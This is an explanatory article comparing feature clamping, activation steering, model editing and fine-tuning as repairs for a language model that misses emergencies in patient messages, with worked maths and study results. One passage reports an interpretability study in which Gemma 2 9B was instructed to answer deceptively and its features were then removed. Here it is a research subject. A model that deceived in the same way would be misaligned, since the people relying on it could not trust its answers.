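# Repairing domain errors in language models: feature clamping, activation steering, model editing and fine-tuning compared

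## What are the four ways to repair a model's error?

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of writing so that it can produce text. People who use a released model for a particular job often find that it gets one kind of case wrong while handling similar cases well. Training a new model to fix one such error would cost far more than the fix is worth, so researchers have looked for narrower repairs, four of which have been studied substantially. Feature clamping and activation steering change the numbers a model computes while it runs, whereas model editing and fine-tuning change the model itself.

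A clinic might use a model to read patients' messages and flag emergencies. Most messages are about things like a rash or a sore knee, but occasionally a patient writes something like "baby hasn't really moved since yesterday, can I come in next week?", and the model doesn't flag it. The staff collect these misses, see that they have something in common, and want the model to stop making them.

Models do miss hazards like this in real messages. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged each of 2,000 texts from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and found 165 hazards. GPT-5.5 flagged 53 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49, although both were prompted to err towards escalation. Newer models have since replaced both, and results depend heavily on the test. In *Clinical accuracy,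 safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of only 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory scenarios, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

The errors can be quite specific. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, on written cases. The tool recognised strokes and anaphylaxis, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. Overall, it underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies.

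Calling a model's output an error presupposes a right answer, but clinicians can disagree about how urgent a patient message is. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) point out that judgments of urgency differ by specialty, experience and region. They knew of no accepted urgency scale outside emergency medicine, so they worked with clinicians to write one with six levels. The quality of any repair is limited by the quality of the labels used to identify the model's errors.

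### What there is to change inside a model

A model splits a message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer processes the tokens using weights, billions of numbers across the model that are set in training and stay the same from one message to the next. The model computes its activations anew for every message. At each layer, they form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct missed emergencies in Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector.

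Layers pass information through a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes a result and adds it back. That result stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information. A repair at layer 14 can therefore affect the final answer through every later layer, but any of those layers can also cancel it.

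A vector of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Researchers have found that recognisable concepts often correspond to directions in that space, called features. The further an activation lies along one of these directions, the more active the feature. There are many more features than dimensions, so no one can identify them from the individual numbers. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and pictures.

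The rewriting is approximate, since those autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations and so can leave up to 35% unexplained. People also name each feature by interpreting the texts that activate it, and a feature that activates on every emergency may still have no influence on whether the model raises a flag. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), stresses that high activation does not establish that a component causes anything.

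The software that runs the model applies an intervention on activations. This leaves the weights file unchanged, so the software has to repeat the intervention for every message. Changing the weights produces a different file, and everyone who runs that file gets the changed behaviour with no further step.

### The four repairs

Feature clamping fixes one feature's activation at a chosen value, often zero, while the model runs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that in borderline cases ChatGPT Health's advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends in the story played the symptoms down. If the clinic's model had the same weakness, and its engineers found a feature that was active on such reassurance, they could hold that feature at zero to remove its effect on later layers. They would need an autoencoder for the right layer of their own model and enough labelled messages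 to identify the feature. The autoencoder takes the most resources. Developers usually train one per layer, and according to Zhang and colleagues its dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the activation it reconstructs. The engineers would also need software that can read and overwrite activations, which in practice means running the model themselves. Removing the clamp restores the original model.

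Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or removes one, while the model runs, and it needs no dictionary. To find a direction to add, the engineers might average the activations on emergencies the model caught and subtract the average on emergencies it missed. A strength setting controls how much of the direction is added, and setting it to zero turns the repair off. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning, takes few resources to apply and leaves the weights unchanged. It requires the same access to the model as clamping. The usual complaint is that steering is blunt. *Steer2Edit* (2026) objects that it treats all tokens and internal components uniformly, so a change meant for one worrying phrase also affects the greeting and the signature. The paper proposes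 converting steering into edits of individual components, which does change the weights.

Model editing makes a targeted change to a few weight matrices to replace a specific fact, and engineers usually calculate the change instead of training it. It would suit the clinic if the misses came from one factual error, such as treating a certain drug as safe in late pregnancy. The minimum data is one prompt that brings out the wrong answer and the answer that should replace it. Many methods also use some ordinary text to preserve the model's other knowledge. Only someone who holds the weights can make the edit, and undoing it means restoring a saved copy. Some authors use the term more broadly. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) includes methods that store the new fact outside the model and supply it when a relevant question arrives, but these methods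 leave the weights unchanged.

With fine-tuning, developers train the model further, on examples of the behaviour they want or on rewards for it. They may update all the weights or only some. LoRA, a popular way to reduce the resources needed, freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that the model adds to them. Developers who keep those matrices in a separate file can remove them later, but to undo full fine-tuning they have to return to the earlier model. Fine-tuning needs more labelled data than the other repairs, and clinical labels are expensive. Gatto and colleagues got around this by having a language model infer how urgent a patient's message was from the clinician's existing reply. For example, if the clinician told the patient to go to the emergency department, the message was evidently urgent.

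Fine-tuning is also the only one of the four repairs that a customer can apply to a closed model, because some providers will run the training for them. OpenAI's service accepts example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or a reward. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, however, organisations that had never used the service lost access to it on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot create new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Google still offers fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon for Claude, according to a 2026 blog post by the software company Tessl. A clinic that wants to choose among all four repairs has to run an open model.

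| Repair | What it changes | Data needed | Access needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature clamping | One feature's activation, on every run | An SAE for that layer; examples to pick the feature | Activations | Remove the clamp |
| Activation steering | The activations at a chosen layer or layers, on every run | Contrasting examples, usually fewer than for fine-tuning | Activations | Set the strength to zero |
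| Model editing | A few weight matrices | The corrected fact and a prompt for it | Weights | Restore the saved weights |
| Fine-tuning | All weights, some of them, or added LoRA matrices | Many labelled examples, or a reward | Weights, or a provider's service | Return to the earlier model or detach the LoRA matrices |

Zhang and colleagues rate localised changes to the weights as the stronger kind of control, with low side effects and high resource demands. They rate run-time interventions as moderate in both strength and side effects, with low resource demands. These ratings cover whole families of methods across very different tasks, so they are of little use for predicting how well a method will repair one error at one clinic, and somebody has to measure that directly.

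### Five measures of a repair

The correction rate is the share of previously wrong cases that the repaired model gets right. Taken alone, it can make a harmful repair look useful. Suppose the clinic tests its model on 130 emergencies, and the model catches 50 and misses 80. After the repair, it catches 20 of the 80 it used to miss, a correction rate of 25%. But it now misses 25 of the 50 it used to catch. The disruption rate, the share of previously right cases that the repaired model gets wrong, is 50%, and total detections fall from 50 to 45.

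Subtracting the disruption rate from the correction rate doesn't give the net gain, because the two rates are shares of different groups. If a better model catches 900 of 1,000 emergencies, a repair with a correction rate of 50% and a disruption rate of 10% gains 50 of the 100 cases the model missed but loses 90 of the 900 it caught. At a given correction rate, a repair to a more accurate model needs a lower disruption rate to produce a net gain.

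Harmless messages that the model correctly left unflagged also count as previously right cases, but a test that covers only emergencies can't show whether a repair has made the model start flagging them. On such a test, a model that flagged every message would have a perfect correction rate and lose no detections. One of the simpler classifiers in the Medicaid study by Basu and colleagues came close to this, catching 160 of the 165 hazards but also flagging 1,665 of the 1,835 harmless messages. The correction and disruption rates in *Interpretability without actionability* cover only emergencies, so they don't account for such false alarms.

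Some messages are also so close to the model's dividing line that any disturbance will push them across it, in either direction. Researchers therefore repeat a run-time intervention with a random feature or direction. If this control also fixes 20 of the 80 misses, the engineers have no evidence that the feature they chose had anything to do with the error.

Generalisation is whether the correction holds on rephrased questions and in new situations that depend on the same point. Work on model editing treats these separately. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) adopts definitions in which *rephrase accuracy* covers paraphrases of the original prompt and *portability* covers related questions that depend on the new fact. For the drug in late pregnancy, a paraphrase would ask about the same drug in other words. A portability test might describe a woman 35 weeks pregnant who has taken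 something for her back and mentions only the brand name. Patients write messages like hers, so a repair that passes only the paraphrase test will do little to improve the replies they get.

A side effect is any change in behaviour outside the error being repaired. Model-editing researchers measure part of this as *locality*. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* defines locality as the fraction of token positions, on prompts unrelated to the edit, at which the edited model makes the same prediction as the original. This measure penalises harmless changes of wording and misses side effects that don't appear on the chosen prompts.

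Improving generalisation tends to increase side effects, because a change broad enough to cover every paraphrase can easily affect neighbouring cases. *KLOD* (2026) compared editing methods over 3,000 successive edits. Two methods based on fine-tuning learned the new facts and applied them to rephrased questions, but their locality, or freedom from side effects, collapsed on CounterFact, a standard set of test facts. The paper's own method had the best locality of the editing methods in every setting but lost some generalisation. On one 7-billion-parameter model and a second set of facts, it scored 99.9 for edit success, 87.9 for generalisation and 78.5 for locality. These edits changed single facts, which are easier to define and score than a habit of missing emergencies. The survey's low ratings for side effects look optimistic compared with these results.

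Durability is whether the correction persists after someone trains the model further, compresses it or replaces it. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* includes persistence in its definition of a reliable edit. Many clinics only partly control whether a correction lasts. A model fine-tuned through OpenAI runs only until the company retires its base model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, or less if safety or compliance requires it.

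## What kind of error is it, and could it be fixed without changing the model?

Two models can miss the same emergency for different reasons, and a better prompt alone can fix some of these problems. The clinic's model might lack a medical fact or hold an outdated one. It might represent the right information in its activations but not use it. It might flag a message only when an emergency is nearly certain, or its answer might depend on a detail unrelated to how ill the patient is. Engineers can test for each cause with fairly little effort, although no single test is conclusive.

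### A missing or outdated fact

A model's weights stay fixed after training ends, so its medical knowledge becomes outdated when guidance changes. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the consequences in cancer care. A model with outdated knowledge may assign the wrong stage to a tumour, which misdirects treatment, or recommend a treatment that newer guidelines have replaced. It may also justify the old advice with evidence that was valid at the time, which makes the error harder to spot.

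Engineers can test whether the model lacks a fact by adding the fact to the prompt and asking again. If the clinic's model fails to flag a message from a woman in late pregnancy who is taking an unsafe painkiller, the engineers add a sentence saying that the drug is unsafe at that stage. If the model now flags the message, it probably lacked the fact, and the clinic has a fix that doesn't require changing the model. But the sentence may only have led the model to use information it already represented.

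If the answer stays wrong after the model is given the fact, the model may still have lacked it beforehand, because models often use supplied facts incompletely. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, and had another model grade the responses. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 90.8% of responses reflected the revision but only 58.5% incorporated it fully. Common faults included leaving out a critical condition and applying the advice to the wrong group of patients. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 98.0% and 77.9%. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the revised evidence, clinically correct responses rose from 80.2% to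 82.6%, but full incorporation did not improve significantly.

### Information the model represents but does not use

In one case from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a patient who takes metoprolol for ischaemic heart disease describes chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model answered that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety. It also mentioned the heart disease and listed warning signs that would need urgent care, such as new or severe chest pain. Clinicians confirmed this as a mistake because the answer, despite containing the relevant facts, made emergency care conditional when the patient needed immediate triage advice.

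In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often something similar happens in oncology. They gave nine models 2,005 decisions, 1,586 from US cancer guidelines and 419 from published colorectal cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of the decisions, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final answer did not follow it. The rate was highest for cautious models such as Qwen 3.6-Plus, which often listed the right treatment and then asked for more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, but only because it committed more readily to an action, often the wrong one.

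These cases are a small part of the problem, since even the best model fully matched the guideline on only 37% of the guideline questions. The scoring program matched text, so it could give credit for a correct step that the model had only listed among several options.

A model's activations can contain information that never reaches its written answer. Engineers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label such as "emergency" from the activations. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random emergency above a random harmless message, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Basu and colleagues' probe scored 0.98 on a model whose answers caught 45% of hazards. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three open models on 60 triage cases, with scores of 0.95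 to 1.00 from the activations on the patient's story. At the token where the model was about to choose its answer, the score fell to about 0.8 in Gemma 3 12B and to chance in Qwen3-8B.

A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in Gemma 2 9B with a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers told the model to answer deceptively, then removed sparse autoencoder features from its activations. Removing features that affected both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mainly affected the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Even the more effective removals did not repair the model. In one test, 86 answers changed from true to false, only 4 changed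 from false to true, and accuracy did not improve.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports an even clearer separation in models that process bracket sequences. Probes could read three variables from the activations, but the models used only one of them.

A probe can also score well by memorising words. If most emergencies in the clinic's sample mention bleeding, the probe may have learned little more than that word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check called a control task, in which researchers give words random labels and test how well a probe learns them. If the probe learns the random labels just as well, its high score on emergencies is poor evidence that the model represents urgency.

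Finally, the AUROC measures only ranking. A model could rank every emergency above every rash and still flag too few emergencies because its threshold for flagging is too high.

### The wrong threshold

ChatGPT Health may have had this problem. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, it missed just over half of the clear-cut emergencies but raised false alarms on only about 10% of the other cases. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that much of this shortfall came from how the tool weighed missed emergencies against false alarms, and less from an inability to distinguish the patients who were in danger.

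The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a patient has probability *p* of needing emergency care. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed emergency, while referring the patient has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Referral is the cheaper choice whenever *p* exceeds this threshold:

*p\** = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed emergency)

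If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

The test is to state in the prompt how bad each kind of mistake is and see whether the decisions change. Yamin and colleagues did this with six models, each at three reasoning settings. One prompt asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and a separate prompt asked for a yes-or-no decision. Of the eight versions of the decision prompt, one gave no priorities and seven stated in plain language how much worse one mistake was than the other, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The main analysis covered 576 written cases, 64 of them emergencies. A second analysis used 1,248 cases and also counted a case as an emergency if physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department at once or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

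The models' probability estimates ranked the main set of cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, caught more emergencies when the prompt treated a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share it caught rose by roughly 50% on the main set, with no increase in unnecessary referrals, and by roughly 30% on the larger set, with a slight increase.

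Lowering a threshold normally adds false alarms, but ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probability estimates would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The threshold therefore can't be the whole explanation. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the tool may not have applied one consistent trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms. They could not check this directly because that version of the tool is no longer available and its system prompt is not public.

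Some models also respond poorly when told how bad each kind of error is, so a failed test doesn't rule out a bad threshold. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted when reasoning was off or minimal, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than the prompt required. In such cases the clinic can ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software apply a cutoff, which staff choose using cases they have already reviewed. This works even if the model's probabilities are too high or too low overall, as long as they rank patients correctly. The clinic must still decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more emergency, which is a value judgment.

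### A misleading cue

One misleading cue is a relative's reassurance, which made ChatGPT Health's advice less urgent in borderline cases. Another is the chief complaint, the main reason a patient gives for seeking care. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes models that rely too heavily on it when a case unfolds in stages. One can test a suspected cue by writing two versions of a message that differ only in that cue and comparing the answers.

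Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the answer format in this way, keeping the clinical text identical and adding a multiple-choice instruction to one version. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases with multiple choice and 71.7% in free text, whereas the larger Gemma 3 12B did better with multiple choice, at 81.7% against 71.7%. The researchers then tried every other way of assigning the letters A to D to the four options. The smaller model's average accuracy rose to 69.8%, so the original lettering seems to account for most of its difficulty with multiple choice.

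A test's answer format can create an error that patients would never encounter. In an earlier experiment on emergency asthma, summarised by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right 0% to 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter and 100% of the time when they answered in free text. Two Claude models showed no such drop. Engineers should therefore reproduce an error in the format the clinic uses before they try to repair it.

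If the model answers the two versions differently, the cue affects the answer, but the comparison doesn't show how this happens inside the model. It can also be hard to change a cue without changing the medical facts. When a husband writes that his wife "gets this every month", he may be offering empty reassurance or useful medical history.

### Retrieval and separate checking

A clinic with hundreds of facts to correct can't put them all in every prompt. Retrieval-based correction stores them outside the model and retrieves them as needed. *MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025) stores each fact under a key that describes the question it answers, such as how to treat a named disease. A small network turns keys and incoming questions into vectors so the system can compare them. If a question is close enough to a key, the system adds the fact to the model's input as a short series of learned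 vectors. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

With 100 facts stored for Meditron-7B, a medical model, MedREK produced the new answer to 74.5% of the target questions and 70.5% of rephrased ones, and it preserved 99.5% of unrelated answers. MEMIT, a model-editing method, scored 70.3%, 49.2% and 89.7% on the same measures. On a second set of facts, mostly about drugs, MedREK retrieved the right entry 99.7% of the time but scored only 78.0% for producing the new answer, so most of the failures came after retrieval. Models similarly failed to apply guideline revisions they had been given.

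These tests used deliberately false facts, such as thiamine instead of biotin as the treatment for multiple carboxylase deficiency. The results show that retrieval can override an answer, but Xia and colleagues did not test it on the models' own errors. Retrieval also does little to correct a general tendency to underestimate urgency, because no single stored fact would fix it.

A separate checker examines the output, so it can catch errors whatever their cause. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two instances of a language model to look for an error in a clinical note. If they disagree, a third reads their reasoning and confidence scores and decides. On MEDEC, a public set of clinical notes, the best version was 77.0% accurate at judging whether a note contained an error and 71.6% accurate at identifying the faulty sentence. The same model working alone scored 69.6% and 31.8%.

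The first two checkers disagreed on 11.6% of notes about whether there was an error when both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on 20.2% when both ran on GPT-4o-mini. A clinic could send these disputes to a nurse instead of a third model, which at those rates would mean reviewing 116 to 202 of every 1,000 notes. The nurse would never see an error that both checkers missed, and models can fail on the same cases. In the oncology study, there were no correct answers from any of the nine models for 42.1% of the questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict which cases are beyond a model's competence and pass them to a clinician. Models can't be relied on to hand over such cases themselves. According to research cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), they often answer even when they have the option to abstain.

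Sending more cases to people catches more errors but saves less work. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) therefore measures the share of cases a checker accepts automatically and the reduction in accepted errors. The workload left to people can be heavy. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) describes a system that isn't a language model and could answer "preterm", "not preterm" or "either". Its answers included the true outcome about 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them were "either". *CURA* (2026) plots the number of missed events per 1,000 patients against the share of patients the model handles alone, which would help a clinic decide how much to automate.

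### Which repair each cause suggests

If these measures aren't enough, the cause of the error can help engineers choose which repair to try first. The following pairings of causes and repairs are hypotheses.

A missing fact points to model editing, although fine-tuning may work better when a guideline revision changes many connected recommendations.

If the model represents the urgency of a message but doesn't use it, activation steering or feature clamping might increase its influence on the decision. This should work only if later layers respond to the direction engineers change. If they don't, engineers would have to change the weights, most likely by fine-tuning.

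If the error is a bad threshold, steering could shift it by an adjustable amount, and fine-tuning could train the model on decisions that reflect the clinic's priorities. But if steering only lowers the threshold, the model will also flag more harmless messages.

An error caused by a misleading cue is the most natural case for clamping a feature to zero, but clamping would also remove the cue where it is medically relevant. Fine-tuning on pairs of messages that differ only in the cue might avoid that problem.

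The clinic's missed emergencies may have different causes, so the engineers should test individual messages before choosing one repair for all of them.

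## How do feature clamping and activation steering work?

Feature clamping and activation steering both add a multiple of some direction to a model's activations. Steering uses a multiple chosen in advance, usually the same one at every token, while clamping adds or subtracts whatever amount is needed at each token to bring the feature to a chosen value.

### Clamping a feature

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes the activation *h* of one token at one layer and computes a value for every feature in the dictionary:

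*z* = σ(*hE* + *b*)

Here *E* is a matrix and *b* a list of offsets, both learned in training. The function σ turns weak values into zeros. In Gemma Scope, Google's public set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, each feature has its own threshold, and σ sets any value below it to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few values that remain:

*ĥ* = *zD* + *c*

Each row of the matrix *D* is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation *ĥ* is a fixed vector *c* plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that the goal of training is to minimize both the squared difference between *h* and *ĥ* and the number of features with non-zero values.

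To clamp feature *i*, the software replaces its value *zᵢ* with a chosen value *v*, leaves the other values alone and decodes again. Passing the result straight to the next layer would disturb the model, because it would remove the part of *h* that the autoencoder can't reproduce, *e* = *h* − *ĥ*, at every token, even where the feature already had the value *v*.

Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this by adding *e* back after decoding, as Templeton and colleagues did. The effect is to keep *h* and add only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions. Those two differ in a single feature, so everything else cancels:

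*h′* = *h* + (*v* − *zᵢ*)*dᵢ*

where *dᵢ* is the feature's direction.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. In this example, the activation *h* is (2, 1), and a feature has a value of 1.5 and a direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Clamping the feature to 0 subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) from *h*, which leaves (1.1, −0.2). If the autoencoder rebuilt *h* as (1.8, 1.1), the error *e* would be (0.2, −0.1). If the engineers forgot to add *e* back, the next layer would receive (0.9, −0.1) with the clamp and (1.8, 1.1) without it.

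Adding *e* back protects the rest of the activation, but it can preserve part of the concept the engineers wanted to remove. If the chosen feature captures only some of the influence of a relative's reassurance, the remaining influence stays in *e* or in other features, where later layers can still use it.

### Adding a steering vector

The simplest steering vector is the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of texts:

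*w* = (mean of *h* over the first group) − (mean of *h* over the second group)

Averaging smooths out details that vary from message to message, and subtracting removes whatever the groups have in common. If emergencies the clinic's model caught have an average activation of (2.6, 1.8) and the ones it missed have an average of (2.0, 1.0), then *w* = (0.6, 0.8). The software adds this vector with a strength α:

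*h′* = *h* + α*w*

With α = 2, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.2, 2.6).

The subtraction keeps every difference between the groups, including ones the engineers don't want. If the model mostly catches emergencies that mention bleeding and misses those that mention fever, *w* will point partly towards bleeding. Pairs of messages that differ only in urgency would give a cleaner direction.

Researchers can also train a steering vector by adjusting its numbers step by step until the model produces the answers they want, which takes more computation than averaging.

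### Removing a direction

To remove a direction completely, engineers project it out. For a direction *d* of length 1, the formula is:

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

The dot product *h* · *d* measures how far the activation extends along *d*. Here it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6).

| Intervention on *h* = (2, 1) | Amount of *d* added | Result | Extent along *d* afterwards |
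|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp the feature to 0 | −1.5 | (1.1, −0.2) | 0.5 |
| Steer with strength +2 | +2 | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |
| Project *d* out | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Clamping the feature to zero removed less than projection did because the encoder computes the feature's value with its own weights and offset, so that value may not equal the activation's dot product with *d*. Projection also acts at tokens where the feature is inactive, since nearly every activation has some component along any given direction.

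Engineers can make a projection permanent by changing the weights. A component of a layer typically writes to the residual stream by multiplying a list of numbers *a* by an output matrix *W*, so its output *aW* is a weighted sum of the rows of *W*. If engineers subtract from each row the part that lies along *d*, the output has no part along *d* either. They have to do the same to every other matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies each token's initial vector, and to any offsets. The stream then never contains *d*, just as if the software had projected it out at every layer.

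Steering can't be built into the same matrices, because it adds the same vector α*w* whatever the component computes. No matrix *W* can do this, since *aW* is zero when *a* is all zeros. Building steering into the model would require a bias term, which the layer adds regardless of its input, and many open models have none at that point.

Some weight edits are equivalent to steering with a strength that varies with the activation *a*, and they need no special software once made. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) analyses a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model prone to getting stuck in loops. Astra wrote a program that changed some of the model's output matrices, and a widely read blog post presented this as a new way of optimising weights. According to ZhiW, the change is equivalent to steering along a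 fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on *a*. Training a vector to set that strength could improve the result further.

### How much control do these methods give?

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concept in text.

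| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
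| Linear probe used as a steering vector | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features and most other steering methods did poorly. The exception was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed. It learns one direction for both detection and steering, and it scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. Training alone doesn't explain this success, because another kind of trained vector scored lowest, at 0.026.

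The SAE features' weakness may have come partly from their labels. A language model wrote the labels, and Wu and colleagues note that such labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. An engineer who steers with a mislabelled feature pushes the model towards the wrong concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation in May 2026 by replacing the automatic labels with ones based on human tags. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of sites where users tag their own questions. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to influence the output, then kept the 50 best matches. On the AxBench scoring system, these features scored close to the LoRA result but below prompting.

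This is good evidence that some SAE features can steer well. It is weaker evidence that engineers can find such a feature for a given error, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts with the best-matching features, whereas AxBench chose its list of concepts in advance. The clinic has to repair the error it has, whether or not a matching feature is available.

Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an advantage in this comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. If the clinic has already tried better prompts and still missed emergencies, prompting's high average score is little help. AxBench also measured whether a method could insert a topic into an answer, and a method that does this well could still fail to correct a triage decision.

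### Choosing the feature, the layer and the strength

A feature that detects a concept well may still be poor for steering. This limits the most obvious way to find a feature, which is to look for one that is active on the messages the model gets wrong and inactive on the others. AxBench found that choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than either set of SAE features.

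A causal test changes a feature and measures the effect on the output. Testing every feature in a large dictionary this way would take too long, so engineers would probably use correlation to draw up a shortlist and then clamp each candidate. They would compare the number of corrected answers with the number corrected by clamping random features. Correlation alone can still be useful. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected features only by their match with human tags, without checking their likely influence, the features still tended to produce the tagged topic.

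How well steering works also depends on the layer. Wu and colleagues tried two layers in each model, and the difference of means steered better at the earlier one. On the larger model, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. When the change is made at a later layer, fewer layers remain to act on it. The best layer for steering may differ from the one used to train the autoencoder. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B but got better results when they added its directions at layer 33.

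Too little strength has no effect, and too much produces nonsense. In AxBench, every increase in strength made answers less relevant to the instruction, for every method tested. At the earlier layers, the concept first became more prominent and then faded as strength increased. The right strength also differs between features. When McKenzie and colleagues applied one strength to all of them, some features turned the output into gibberish while others barely changed it. Engineers therefore have to tune the strength for each feature and run the final test on messages they didn't use for tuning, or the result will look better than it is.

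Doubling the strength of a steering vector doesn't necessarily double its effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, one at each of four strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so ordinary steering vectors may rarely do so. The experiments still show that engineers can't infer the effect of one strength from another, or the effect of two repairs together from each repair alone.

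### Acting only when a condition is met

A clamp or steering vector that is always on can affect every message, including the ones the model handles well. Conditional clamping limits this by checking the values of selected features at each token and changing the activation only if at least one exceeds a threshold.

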